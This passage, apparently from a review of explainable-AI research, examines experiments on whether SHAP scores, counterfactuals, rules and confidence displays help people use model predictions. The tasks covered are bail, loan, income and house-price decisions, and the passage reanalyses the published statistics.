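The scores in this experiment fall in a narrow range, with participants averaging 0.768 and the model 0.803. Since 32.3% of the defendants broke the terms of their release, someone who answered 30% every time without reading a profile would have scored about 0.78, more than the average participant. A model's estimate can help lay participants largely by stopping them from giving extreme answers.

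### SHAP lists and counterfactuals

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, say that Green and Chen's list did not improve performance, and they ran a similar experiment with SHAP. After exclusions, they had 559 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each assessed 30 defendants from the COMPAS data on a scale from 0 to 10, giving 16,770 predictions in total. The model had an AUC of 0.68 and used age, prior convictions, two counts of juvenile charges, offence type and whether the charge was a felony. The profiles also showed race and gender, which the model did not use.

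Each participant worked in one of six conditions, including the data-only and model-only conditions. The complete SHAP condition added a list of features that raised the defendant's score and a list of features that lowered it. Both lists were in order of importance but had no numbers. The selective SHAP condition showed only the top feature from each list.

In the last two conditions, participants saw counterfactual explanations, which were three altered versions of the defendant that would have moved the model's score across the line between low and high risk. Any of the six features could change in the diverse version, but only age, prior convictions and the charge level could change in the selective version.

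| Condition | Prediction score | Gain | Rated the model's accuracy in line with its record | Rated its fairness in line with its record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-only | 0.76 | 0.56 | no | no |
| Complete SHAP | 0.76 | 0.54 | no | yes |
| Selective SHAP | 0.75 | 0.47 | no | no |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 | yes | no |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 | no | no |

All five groups did better than the data-only group, whose average prediction score was about 0.71, calculated from the published gains. None matched the model's 0.80. No explanation significantly improved on showing the model's score alone, and all four groups given explanations gained less than the group shown only that score. With complete SHAP lists, the difference was only about 0.002.

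The data-only group did worse than someone answering 50% every time. This may be partly because participants were asked how likely the defendant was to commit another crime before trial, while the outcome usually taken from ProPublica's file covers two years. If Ibrahim and colleagues scored answers against the two-year outcome, the model helped partly by showing people what level of risk to expect.

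Ibrahim and colleagues used influence to study calibration. They do not report average influence for each condition, so the paper doesn't show whether SHAP lists made people follow the model more. Each participant saw a different set of 30 defendants, and the model happened to be more accurate on some sets than on others. In all five conditions, participants gave the model more weight when it was more accurate on their set. The SHAP lists don't explain this, because it also happened in the model-only condition. Participants were not told who had reoffended, so they were probably reacting to how clear-cut the profiles looked.

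People were much worse at reporting this. Their confidence was not related to their performance in any condition. Only the diverse counterfactual group rated the model's accuracy in line with its record on their cases, and only the complete SHAP group did so for its fairness. Fairness here means the difference between the model's false-alarm rates for black and white defendants. These two results are weak evidence because they come from 20 tests of confidence, ratings and response to unfairness, and about one in 20 would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

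Diverse counterfactuals also gave the only significant improvement on cases where the model was wrong. But participants who saw them gained less overall than those who saw only the score, so they must have done worse than the score-only group on cases where the model was right. The same pattern would appear if they had followed the model less.

### Racial differences in the adjustments

In every condition of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, participants adjusted the model's scores further down for black defendants than for white ones. The gap was 0.15 when participants saw only the score. It was larger with every type of explanation, reaching 0.59 with diverse counterfactuals. Among Green and Chen's participants in 2018, the difference between black and white defendants was in the opposite direction.

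Ibrahim and colleagues think that people had heard about racial bias in such tools and corrected for it. One participant wrote, "I tended to downgrade its risk scores of African-American subjects." The cause could also be that the model gave black defendants higher scores on average, so people who moved every score towards the middle lowered those defendants' scores more without considering race. In that case, explanations that made people follow the model less would widen the gap. No explanation significantly reduced the difference between participants' own false-alarm rates for black and white defendants.

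In written comments, one participant reported forgetting about age repeatedly until they saw it in the list. Feature scores could in principle help people by directing their attention in this way. Others rejected a list because they disagreed about which features were signs of high risk. Participants complained about the counterfactuals more often and more specifically. The software generated these at random, so some showed a very different age or an unrelated crime, and one participant objected to one in which extra juvenile charges lowered the score. Most groups rated their explanations as moderately useful, but people who found them more useful did not perform better.

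Other researchers have used recidivism profiles. Wang and Yin compared several kinds of explanation, and some teams added a language model's commentary.

### Anchor rules on COMPAS and income data

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020, final version 2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues asked for yes/no answers, which makes accuracy easier to interpret. They assigned 300 online participants to six groups of 50. Half the participants judged whether COMPAS defendants had reoffended, and half judged whether people in US census records had high incomes. In each half, one group saw only the data, one also saw a prediction, and one saw the data, a prediction and an explanation. After ten practice cases, each person judged 50 more and learned the right answer after each one.

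The explanations came from Anchors, a method by the developers of LIME. An Anchor is a rule, such as the invented example "more than five prior convictions and under 25, so will reoffend". In cases similar to the one being explained, as long as both conditions hold, changing the other columns almost never changes the model's prediction. Anchors don't give each feature a number or a sign, so the experiment is indirect evidence about SHAP and LIME.

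On the census data, where the model was right 84% of the time, people did significantly better with a prediction than without. Adding the rule made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On COMPAS, where the model was right 69% of the time, neither the prediction nor the rule had a significant effect. People were right 63.7% of the time with the profile alone. If they had sided with the model in a random half of their disagreements, their accuracy would have risen by less than three percentage points. The margin of error for comparing two groups of 50 was about 3.6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain that small from either the prediction or the rule.

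Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and explanations did not change this. Explanations also did not increase agreement with the model, confidence or the time taken. The fraud analysts, by contrast, grew more confident with LIME and TreeInterpreter. Showing participants the prediction without an explanation raised their confidence slightly compared with the data-only condition.

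Few participants beat the model. On COMPAS, 10 of the 50 who saw only the prediction beat it, as did 3 of the 50 who also saw the rule. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that seeing the rule made people do worse. On the census data, 1 of 100 participants beat the model.

### Younger defendants and what-if controls

People might contribute more to decisions when cases are unlike those in the model's training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this by training models only on defendants aged 25 or over (26 or over for COMPAS). Participants judged ten defendants from that age range (in-distribution) and ten younger ones (out-of-distribution). Half of each set had reoffended or broken the terms of release, so random guessing would be right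 50% of the time on average.

| Dataset | Defendants | People alone | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | older | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| ICPSR | younger | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | older | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| COMPAS | younger | 54.5% | 56.1% |

Liu and colleagues compared two displays. The static one showed the prediction and coloured each feature according to whether it pointed towards or away from a violation. The interactive one also listed the model's weights and let participants change the profile, for example by moving an age slider, to see whether the prediction changed. Some participants saw a display only in training, some saw one throughout, and a control group saw neither. Each dataset had 1,296 participants, 216 in each of six conditions.

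No condition significantly changed accuracy on either dataset, for older or younger defendants. The margin of error was about three points, so a large benefit is unlikely. People with help did worse than the model on older defendants and about as well as it on younger ones, where the model's accuracy was close to chance. They never significantly outperformed it. No condition showed the model's prediction alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the coloured features from the effect of the prediction. In a third task, guessing professions from short biographies, the model was about 20 points more accurate than people on familiar cases, and its help raised their accuracy on those cases.

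On the ICPSR data, participants agreed with wrong predictions less often for younger defendants than for older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at spotting the model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. But the control group, who never saw a prediction, showed the same difference, so at least part of it must reflect where people's own judgements happened to differ from the model's.

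Showing the prediction raised agreement with wrong predictions, and the what-if controls did not lower it. On ICPSR, agreement with wrong predictions was highest among people who had the controls throughout, though not significantly higher than with the static display. Participants still found the interactive help more useful. Those in interactive conditions took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

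The controls may also have drawn participants' attention to the wrong features. When asked which features had influenced them most, ICPSR participants who had used the controls chose age and offence type more often and prior convictions less often. Unlike offence type, prior convictions are among the three ICPSR features most closely related to the outcome. COMPAS participants who had used the controls chose race and sex more often.

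A pilot in which 15 students talked through their decisions suggests another obstacle, because participants tended to reject predictions when the explanation contradicted their intuitions, whether or not the pattern was real. One student asked why a violent offence made the model more likely to predict that a defendant would keep the terms of release. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may behave more carefully, but the display showed only the direction of the effect.

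### Noticing a biased model

Feature lists might expose a model that treats groups unfairly, even if they don't improve accuracy. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this with small loans instead of defendants in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They assigned an invented gender to each applicant in real loan records, making late repayment more common among the women, and trained a model on those records. For each of the 350 participants who stayed in the study, the model approved 40% of the women and 60% of the men, a ratio of 0.67.

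Each participant judged ten applicants at a time, five women and five men.

Some participants saw the applicant's gender, a protected feature that the model used directly. Others instead saw the applicant's university, which was a proxy, or stand-in, for gender. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so the model could treat women worse without having a gender column. About three fifths of the participants also saw a bar chart of each feature's contribution to the prediction.

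The bars made people more likely to call the model unfair when one of the bars was for gender, but not when the model was biased through the applicant's university. In both cases, participants who saw the bars made less fair decisions, because they approved fewer women than participants who didn't see them. Some treated the model's bias against women's colleges as a fact about the colleges' quality. One justified a rejection by writing, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

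Participants' measured accuracy rose when they saw the bars, but this isn't evidence that the bars improved their judgment. Goyal and colleagues had built the link between gender and late repayment into the data, so decisions that followed the bias counted as accurate.

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed a common fairness test, which requires the approval rate for women to be at least 80% of the rate for men. They also told some of the university group which colleges were linked to women. People in the university group who had the bars then approved more women, and their decisions became fairer. Their decisions were still no fairer than those of people who had received neither the bars nor the warning, so the warning seems to have offset unfairness that the bars had caused.

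*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, the 2026 parole experiment, showed participants how biased the model was overall and how much each feature contributed to that bias, instead of explaining the recommendation for each candidate. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the bias figures. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, so following them could not help.

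Accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. The paper reports that the bias display made decisions fairer because the average gap between a participant's accuracy for black and white candidates fell from 26.6 points with no help to 11.1 points with the display. But participants made 8 decisions without help, 16 with recommendations alone and 32 with the display. Chance alone produces a larger average gap when each percentage is based on fewer decisions. The last column below gives the average gap for an unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time for both groups.

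| Condition | Decisions per racial group | Observed gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | 4 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| Model-only | 8 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Bias display | 16 | 11.1 | 13.7 |

Chance alone would produce a fall of about this size. Before the experiment, the researchers concluded from a simulation that the unequal numbers would not matter, but these figures suggest that they did. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the display reduced bias. The display also lowered usability ratings, from 72.8 out of 100 with recommendations alone to 65.2.

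### From lay participants to judges

Lay samples are most useful for comparing displays. Random assignment makes the groups alike, and judges have some of the same difficulties with a SHAP list as lay readers, such as working out why a violent charge lowers the predicted risk. If a list doesn't help hundreds of attentive lay readers use a score better, its designers need a specific reason to expect it to help judges. One reason might be that judges who have seen many defendants can recognise when a listed feature is misleading.

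How much people rely on the model is much less likely to carry over to judges. Green and Chen's participants gave the model's estimate more weight than their own judgement. Judges in Kentucky appear to have done the opposite after the state began requiring them in 2011 to consult a risk assessment before every pretrial decision. The tool recommended immediate release without a financial condition for 90% of defendants, but the share judges released on these terms rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. Racial bias may not carry over either, because lay participants adjusted scores in opposite directions in 2018 and in Ibrahim and colleagues' later study.

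Judges also have to weigh risk against the defendant's liberty and answer for the result, whereas participants in most of these experiments only had to predict the risk. Green and Chen paid theirs for accurate probabilities. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that more accurate predictions may not produce better decisions if a risk score leads officials to give risk more weight than other aims, such as the defendant's liberty. A SHAP list could make judges' estimates more accurate and still lead them to detain people they would otherwise have rightly released.

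## Feature scores and confidence scores in income prediction

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) describe the hope that feature scores can warn people when a model's prediction is uncertain. In such a case, no feature may stand out, so the explanation looks ambivalent and the reader becomes wary of the prediction. A confidence score shows the uncertainty directly. For a yes/no prediction, it is the probability the model assigns to its predicted answer, so it ranges from 50% (a coin toss) to 100%. Zhang and colleagues tested both displays on one task, judging from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

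### What doubt looks like in a bar chart

Two invented profiles show a problem with relying on the bars. About 24% of the people in the census data earned more than $50,000, so the base value here is 0.24.

| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Marital status | +0.26 (married) | −0.04 (separated) |
| Occupation | +0.17 (executive) | +0.03 (sales) |
| Age | +0.05 | +0.02 |
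| Years of education | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Hours per week | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| Three other features | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Probability of more than $50,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Confidence score | 52% (above) | 78% (below) |

The first prediction has the longest bars, but its probability is close to 50% because large positive and negative feature scores nearly cancel out. In the second profile, no feature stands out, but the model is fairly confident. Short bars mean that the output is close to the model's average output, which indicates doubt only if that average is near 50%.

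A careful reader could still infer the model's low confidence by adding up the bars in Zhang and colleagues' chart, which included a bar for the base value as evidence for a low income. In the first profile, the bars for a high income add up to 0.50 and those for a low income to 0.48, including 0.26 for the gap between the base value and 50%. But few people are likely to add up bars by eye, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that readers just check whether the top reasons are sensible. In two of their low-confidence cases, the main reason for predicting a high income was marital status, which would look just as sensible in a high-confidence case.

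### The effect of showing confidence

The first experiment had 72 participants from Mechanical Turk, nine in each of eight conditions. The conditions differed in whether people saw the model's confidence, whether they saw its prediction, and whether the model used marital status. Everyone saw the same eight features. Next to each value, they also saw how many out of ten people with that value earned more than $50,000, such as five out of ten for executives.

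After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants judged 40 more. They gave their own answer, saw the model's information and then chose between their answer and the model's. They received $3, plus 5 cents for each correct final answer and minus 2 cents for each wrong one.

The model was right on 84% of test records, or 83% without marital status. It was right on only 75% of the cases in the experiment, because the researchers drew equal numbers from five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own. Zhang and colleagues wanted the gap between the model's accuracy and the participants' to be small. In an earlier deception-detection experiment by Lai and Tan, the model was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so anything that made people accept more predictions would have raised their accuracy.

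When participants saw the model's prediction, the researchers measured switching, the share of disagreements in which a person took the model's answer. Without the confidence score, people switched about equally often at every level of model confidence. With the score, they switched much more often than without it when confidence was above 80%, about as often between 60% and 80%, and slightly less often below 60%. Agreement with the model, which also counts cases where both gave the same answer from the start, showed a similar but weaker pattern.

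In half of the conditions, participants had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without ever seeing its prediction. They also delegated more often when the model's confidence was high. This is a stricter test of trust, because they couldn't check whether the model's answer looked plausible. Knowing that the model had no data on marital status made no significant difference to how often people relied on it.

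### Why accuracy did not rise

The confidence score led people to trust the model more in the right cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. The average bonus of $1.16 implies that they got about 28 of the 40 cases right, or 70%, which is halfway between their own accuracy and the model's.

In a yes/no task, exactly one side is right in every disagreement. If $m_b$ is the model's accuracy in confidence band $b$ and $h_b$ is people's own accuracy, switching in every disagreement therefore changes accuracy in that band by $m_b - h_b$. Suppose that within a band people can't tell which of the model's answers are right. If the score changes their switching rate by $\Delta s_b$, then over five equal bands

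$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_b \Delta s_b\,(m_b - h_b)$$

Zhang and colleagues found that people were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, though the gap was smaller where the model's confidence was low. People would therefore have been most accurate if they had ignored the confidence score and followed the model every time.

The possible gain was also small. Suppose the gaps in the five bands, from lowest to highest, were 4, 6, 10, 14 and 16 points, averaging the observed 10. If the score raised switching by 30 percentage points in the top two bands and lowered it by 10 in the bottom band, accuracy would rise by 1.7 points, less than one extra correct answer in 40. With 36 people on each side of the comparison, the margin of error was at least three points, so the experiment could easily have missed it.

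Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people and the model tending to err on the same cases. If people had been right 65% of the time in every confidence band, they would have beaten the model in the lowest band, where a well-calibrated model is right about 55% of the time. They would then have reached 77% accuracy, two percentage points better than the model alone, by keeping their own answers in that band and following the model in the others.

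The overlap is unsurprising, since people and the model used the same columns and the figures out of ten came from the model's training data. Some people had marital status when the model didn't, but this gave them little advantage, because the model's accuracy fell by only one point without that column. A low confidence score could be more useful to a loan officer who knows something the model's data doesn't include, such as that an applicant's employer is about to close, because it would signal when to rely on that knowledge.

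### Feature scores instead of confidence

For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited nine new participants, who saw the prediction and a bar chart of SHAP scores. They compared this group with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen only the prediction and one that had also seen the confidence score.

The feature scores had no visible effect on when people trusted the model. People shown feature scores switched at roughly the same rate across the confidence bands, as did people shown only the prediction, and the overall rates for these two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.66). People shown confidence scores switched more often than either group. Agreement and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, though accuracy was slightly lower with feature scores.

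Nine people is a very small group. Each band contained only 72 decisions per condition, and switching was measured only on the disagreements among them. The participants with feature scores also joined separately, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the displays. The experiment is reasonable evidence that SHAP bars don't convey doubt as clearly as a confidence score, but it can't rule out a modest effect.

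Weerts and colleagues (2019) tested what SHAP adds when people already have the confidence score. Their first experiment used the same census task with five features. The participants were 102 undergraduates, although the paper's stated aim is to help domain experts. The students saw ten people whom the model had classified as high earners and judged whether each classification was correct, first without SHAP scores and then with them. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP scores and 61% with them. A further test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction.

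The students' written reflections suggest that some used SHAP to correct the confidence score. One group discounted a low score because SHAP showed that a capital gain had lowered it, which they found counter-intuitive. In a second experiment, 57 people judged whether school students would pass mathematics. For one student, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP scores mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see them. The scores drew attention to absences, but accuracy again did not improve significantly.

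### Later work on uncertainty and explanations

Showing a model's uncertainty can sometimes improve people's accuracy. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) gave 445 people cases from census, credit and student records. Some of the team also worked on the Anchor-rule experiment. People who saw a prediction with its uncertainty did slightly better than those who saw the prediction alone (p = 0.049), and their confidence tracked their accuracy more closely. With the uncertainty information, only 7 of 148 people beat the model, compared with 2 of 150 without it. Marusich and colleagues think so few succeeded because the people and the model had the same information.

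To estimate uncertainty, the team made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recorded how the model's probabilities varied. They checked the estimates against the true answers and say the method isn't meant for real use, where those answers aren't known in advance. The check was also weaker than it looks. The team found that a squared gap between the probability and the outcome above about 0.25 reliably identified the model's mistakes. But for a single prediction, the squared gap exceeds 0.25 exactly when the model gives the true answer less than a 50% chance and therefore predicts the wrong one.

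*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) included the model-only condition that many studies lack. Its 288 participants judged eight loan applications, each described by 11 columns. Some had no help, some saw a prediction with its confidence and the model's overall accuracy, and others saw all of this plus one of four kinds of explanation, including SHAP bars. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people followed the model. SHAP did not significantly improve accuracy at the study's strict 1% threshold (p = 0.035).

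Later that year, Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed the loan data together with an experiment on screening job candidates, also from tabular records. Everyone in this analysis saw a prediction, its confidence and an explanation. The explanation was either local, with a score for each feature of the case, or a rule or summary of the model's behaviour. For correct predictions, the fitted model implies these accuracies:

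| Model's confidence | Rule or summary | Local feature scores |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

Accuracy here measures only how often people agreed with correct predictions, and it was higher with feature scores than with rules or summaries. The table doesn't show whether people also followed more wrong predictions, or whether feature scores helped more than showing only the prediction and confidence score.

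For wrong predictions with low confidence, the effect of feature scores depended on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Feature scores led people with a low need for cognition to copy the model's mistakes less often, and people with a high need to copy them more often. Cau and Spano suggest that the second group may have thought harder about the explanation and convinced themselves that the wrong answer was right.

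This reversal is based on only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041). The copying rates in the text, between 11% and 28%, are also far lower than the regression implies, so only the direction of the effect is usable. The original loan study found no difference in accuracy between people with high and low need for cognition, which is another reason not to choose explanations by personality yet.

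### When the confidence score misleads

A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions with a score of 80% are correct. Zhang and colleagues checked that theirs was, but many models give scores that are too high or too low. SHAP does not correct this, because its feature scores add up to the same model output.

The loan study shows what people do when high confidence accompanies wrong predictions. The figures below combine everyone who had the model's help.

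| Prediction | Confidence | Loans | Followed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | high | 2 | 88% |
| Correct | low | 3 | 57% |
| Wrong | high | 2 | 79% |
| Wrong | low | 1 | 72% |

The model was right on two of the four high-confidence loans and three of the four low-confidence ones. Participants were right about 52% of the time, but would have been right 62.5% of the time if they had accepted every prediction. Cau and Spano deliberately included many wrong predictions, so these eight loans show how readily people follow wrong predictions made with high confidence, but not how reliable the model's confidence scores were in general.

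The confidence scores on the screen were also hard to interpret. Cau and Spano had converted a measure of uncertainty to a scale from 0 to 100, so a score of 40% did not mean that the prediction had a 40% chance of being right. The "low" scores ran from 9% to 43%, although a model that chooses the more likely of two answers gives its choice a probability of at least 50%.

Experiments outside tabular data have varied calibration directly. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from a model that was right 70% of the time. When the model's average confidence was 80% instead of 70%, people followed wrong advice more often (41% against 28%), and the model's help raised their accuracy by 7.2 points instead of 11.9. Only 26% of them noticed that the model was overconfident. In a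 second experiment, the researchers told participants about the overconfidence and gave them feedback. About 74% then recognised it, but they also rejected more correct advice, and overall accuracy did not improve.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, published in 2026, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve logic puzzles with simulated advice. Accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles where the confidence label was calibrated and by 2 points where it wasn't. This contrast is more extreme than in ordinary use, because "calibrated" meant that right answers had high confidence and wrong answers had low confidence, so the label showed whether the advice was correct. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which exaggerated confidence sometimes improved people's decisions.

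Even a well-calibrated score can distort people's confidence in their own answers, which they have to weigh against the model's confidence when deciding whether to follow a prediction. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same census task with 270 people, who judged 40 cases alone, 40 with a model and 40 alone again. The model was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards that level when they worked with the model, and remained closer to it when they worked alone again.

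Participants' own accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout. In the second round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the model, so moving closer to its confidence made their self-assessment worse. In the first round, more confident participants tended to be slightly more accurate, but this relationship disappeared in later rounds. Every participant saw the model's confidence, so the experiment can't fully separate its influence from the effects of practice or of seeing the predictions. Immediate feedback on each answer weakened the drift toward the model's confidence, probably because it reminded people how often they were wrong.

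## Noticing mistakes in house-price estimates

In a yes/no task such as income prediction, people either take the model's answer or keep their own. A price is a number, so people can also move part of the way towards the model, and researchers can measure how far. The usual measure, weight of advice, needs one estimate from before the person sees the model's and one from after:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|p_2-p_1|}{|r-p_1|}$$

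$p_1$ is the person's first estimate, $p_2$ is their final estimate and $r$ is the model's estimate. Green and Chen's influence measure is similar but uses other people's average estimate in place of $p_1$.

Suppose someone prices an apartment at $900,000, sees a model's estimate of $1,300,000 and settles on $1,200,000. They have moved $300,000 of the $400,000 between their first estimate and the model's, so the weight of advice is 0.75. (General practitioners assessing cancer risk averaged about 0.54 in a 2022 study that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites.) If the apartment sold for $1,100,000, the move halved their error from $200,000 to $100,000. They also came closer than the model, because their first estimate was too low and the model's was too high. If it sold for $800,000, the move raised their error from $100,000 to $400,000. Like the influence measure, weight of advice shows how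 much people relied on the model but not whether doing so helped.

The formula also leaves out direction, so someone who moved away from the model's estimate, to $600,000, would get 0.75 too. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, whose final version appeared in 2021, ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants. The task was to price apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone who had a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same estimate from a linear model. Only the presentation of the model differed. It used either two features or all eight, and it was either clear, with its coefficients on the screen, or a black box. The clear two-feature model was

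$$\text{price}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000$$

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one of which had no model. Participants practiced on ten apartments with feedback, then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price.

People guessed the model's predictions best with the clear two-feature version and worst with the clear eight-feature one. But guessing the predictions better didn't make people follow them more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, participants' prices were about as far from the model's with the clear two-feature version as with the black-box eight-feature one (p = 0.50). The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a $50,000 difference. Having any of the models made people more accurate, but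 they would have done better still by copying the model's estimates.

The last two apartments tested whether people noticed mistakes. One was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model estimated its price at $1.19 million. The other was an invented one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, which both models estimated at about $1.5 million. The two-feature model would have estimated $816,000 if the apartment had had only one bathroom. Both apartments were visibly odd because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, whereas the younger defendants in Liu and colleagues' experiment had no such obvious oddity.

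People who had a model priced both apartments higher than people who didn't. For the invented apartment, those who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its overestimate than those who had a black-box model (p = 0.003). The results were the same in a second experiment, which had 750 new participants and divided prices by ten to match typical US home prices.

The evidence for the real apartment is less clear. In both experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report larger pricing errors with a clear model, but no significant difference in how far people's prices were from the model's. These results are hard to reconcile because, for any price between the sale price and the model's estimate, moving further from one means moving closer to the other. They are especially hard to reconcile in the first experiment, where the difference in errors was very large statistically.

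### Information overload and the warning message

In the third experiment, people with a clear model corrected the mistakes about as well as people with a black box. The 999 participants had priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, and then revised their prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that looking at the apartments without a model had given people a chance to notice odd layouts. Participants also gave their final price beside their own first estimate, while people in the earlier experiments gave it beside their guess of the model's prediction. In those earlier experiments, people who knew the coefficients had guessed high, which may have anchored them on a high price.

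This experiment also measured weight of advice, which did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the black-box eight-feature model (p = 0.21). Those models differ both in the number of features and in whether the coefficients are shown. Averaged across the two-feature and eight-feature models, showing the coefficients affected weight of advice (p = 0.001), and the signs of the published test statistics imply an increase. In the first experiment, however, people with the clear eight-feature model strayed further from its predictions than the other groups did from theirs. Showing coefficients therefore had no consistent effect on how closely people followed the model.

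Under the original procedure, used in a pilot, participants saw the model's estimate for each apartment before moving on to the next. Those with the clear two-feature model soon gave first estimates close to the prediction they had not yet seen. They had probably learned how much the model added for each bathroom and used that figure themselves. Weight of advice would not have captured this influence, because it measures only how much people revise their first estimate.

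The fourth experiment tested information overload, the idea that people busy with the coefficients overlook an odd combination of features. The 800 participants used the two-feature model and did not have to guess its predictions. Two of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and one of these was only 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination, with a request to take it into account.

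Without the message, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the excessive estimates than people with the black-box model (p < 0.001 for both apartments). The message moved people away from those estimates, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that the message narrowed this difference for the larger apartment (p about 0.01). For the smaller one, the narrowing could easily be due to chance (p about 0.2).

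Information overload could explain the results, but nobody measured what participants noticed, and two coefficients are not much information. People may have seen the unusual layout and still accepted the price because a visible calculation made it look justified. The message would help in that case too, since it told people which columns to question. In the experiment, the message appeared only on apartments that the model was expected to overprice. In practice, software would have to detect unusual cases and would sometimes flag apartments that the model had priced well.

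### From coefficients to SHAP

None of these experiments used SHAP or LIME, but for a linear model the displays they used are closely related to SHAP and LIME scores. The marginal version of SHAP multiplies each feature's coefficient by the difference between the apartment's value and the average value for that feature. The table shows these scores for the two-feature model's estimate of the larger invented apartment's price, using as the comparison set the ten practice apartments, which average 1.2 bathrooms and 902 square feet.

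| | Coefficient display | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −$260,000 | $1,062,000 |
| Three bathrooms | +$1,050,000 | +$630,000 |
| 726 square feet | +$726,000 | −$176,000 |
| One bedroom | not used | $0 |
| Estimate | $1,516,000 | $1,516,000 |

SHAP might make the bathrooms stand out more, because theirs is the only positive score. The model's mistake is that it ignores how the number of bathrooms compares with the number of bedrooms. Neither display shows this, so people have to think of the comparison themselves to catch the error. The bedroom score of zero describes the model correctly, but a reader could take it to mean that bedrooms don't matter here.

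Two later experiments tested SHAP on house prices and included a condition that showed only the model's estimate. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 online participants priced houses from a synthetic Dutch dataset. They saw the model's estimate alone, with SHAP scores, or with one of two kinds of counterfactual explanation. Over the first 20 houses, SHAP did not significantly reduce pricing errors compared with the estimate alone (p = 0.16). The 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 0.23 standard deviations to an increase of 0.04, so a modest benefit is possible.

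Participants then priced 20 more houses before seeing the model's estimate, and guessed what that estimate would be. Those who had seen SHAP scores were no better at either task. Finally, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to set the price themselves or leave it to the model, and SHAP did not change how often they chose the model. Only one explanation, a counterfactual that gave ranges of values, did better than the estimate alone, and it was not significantly better than SHAP. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so their experiment doesn't test whether people catch its mistakes.

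*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked 421 people to price 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model's help. Participants saw six features, but two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y". Of the two models, one used all six features and the other used only the four that people could understand. Both were off by about 14% on average.

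With the six-feature model, the estimate alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points, and the estimate with SHAP scores in dollars reduced it by 5.88. Highlighting some of the SHAP scores reduced it more, by 6.94 points. To choose the highlights, Guo and colleagues had collected unaided prices from other people and worked out which features gave the model useful information that those prices didn't already reflect. The highlights may therefore have pointed people to useful information missing from their own estimates.

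The benefit depended on the model. With the four-feature model, the highlighted version reduced error by only 5.31 points, less than that model's average across all three displays. Disguising the features also guaranteed that the six-feature model could add to what participants knew, which may not be true of a real model and an experienced estate agent.

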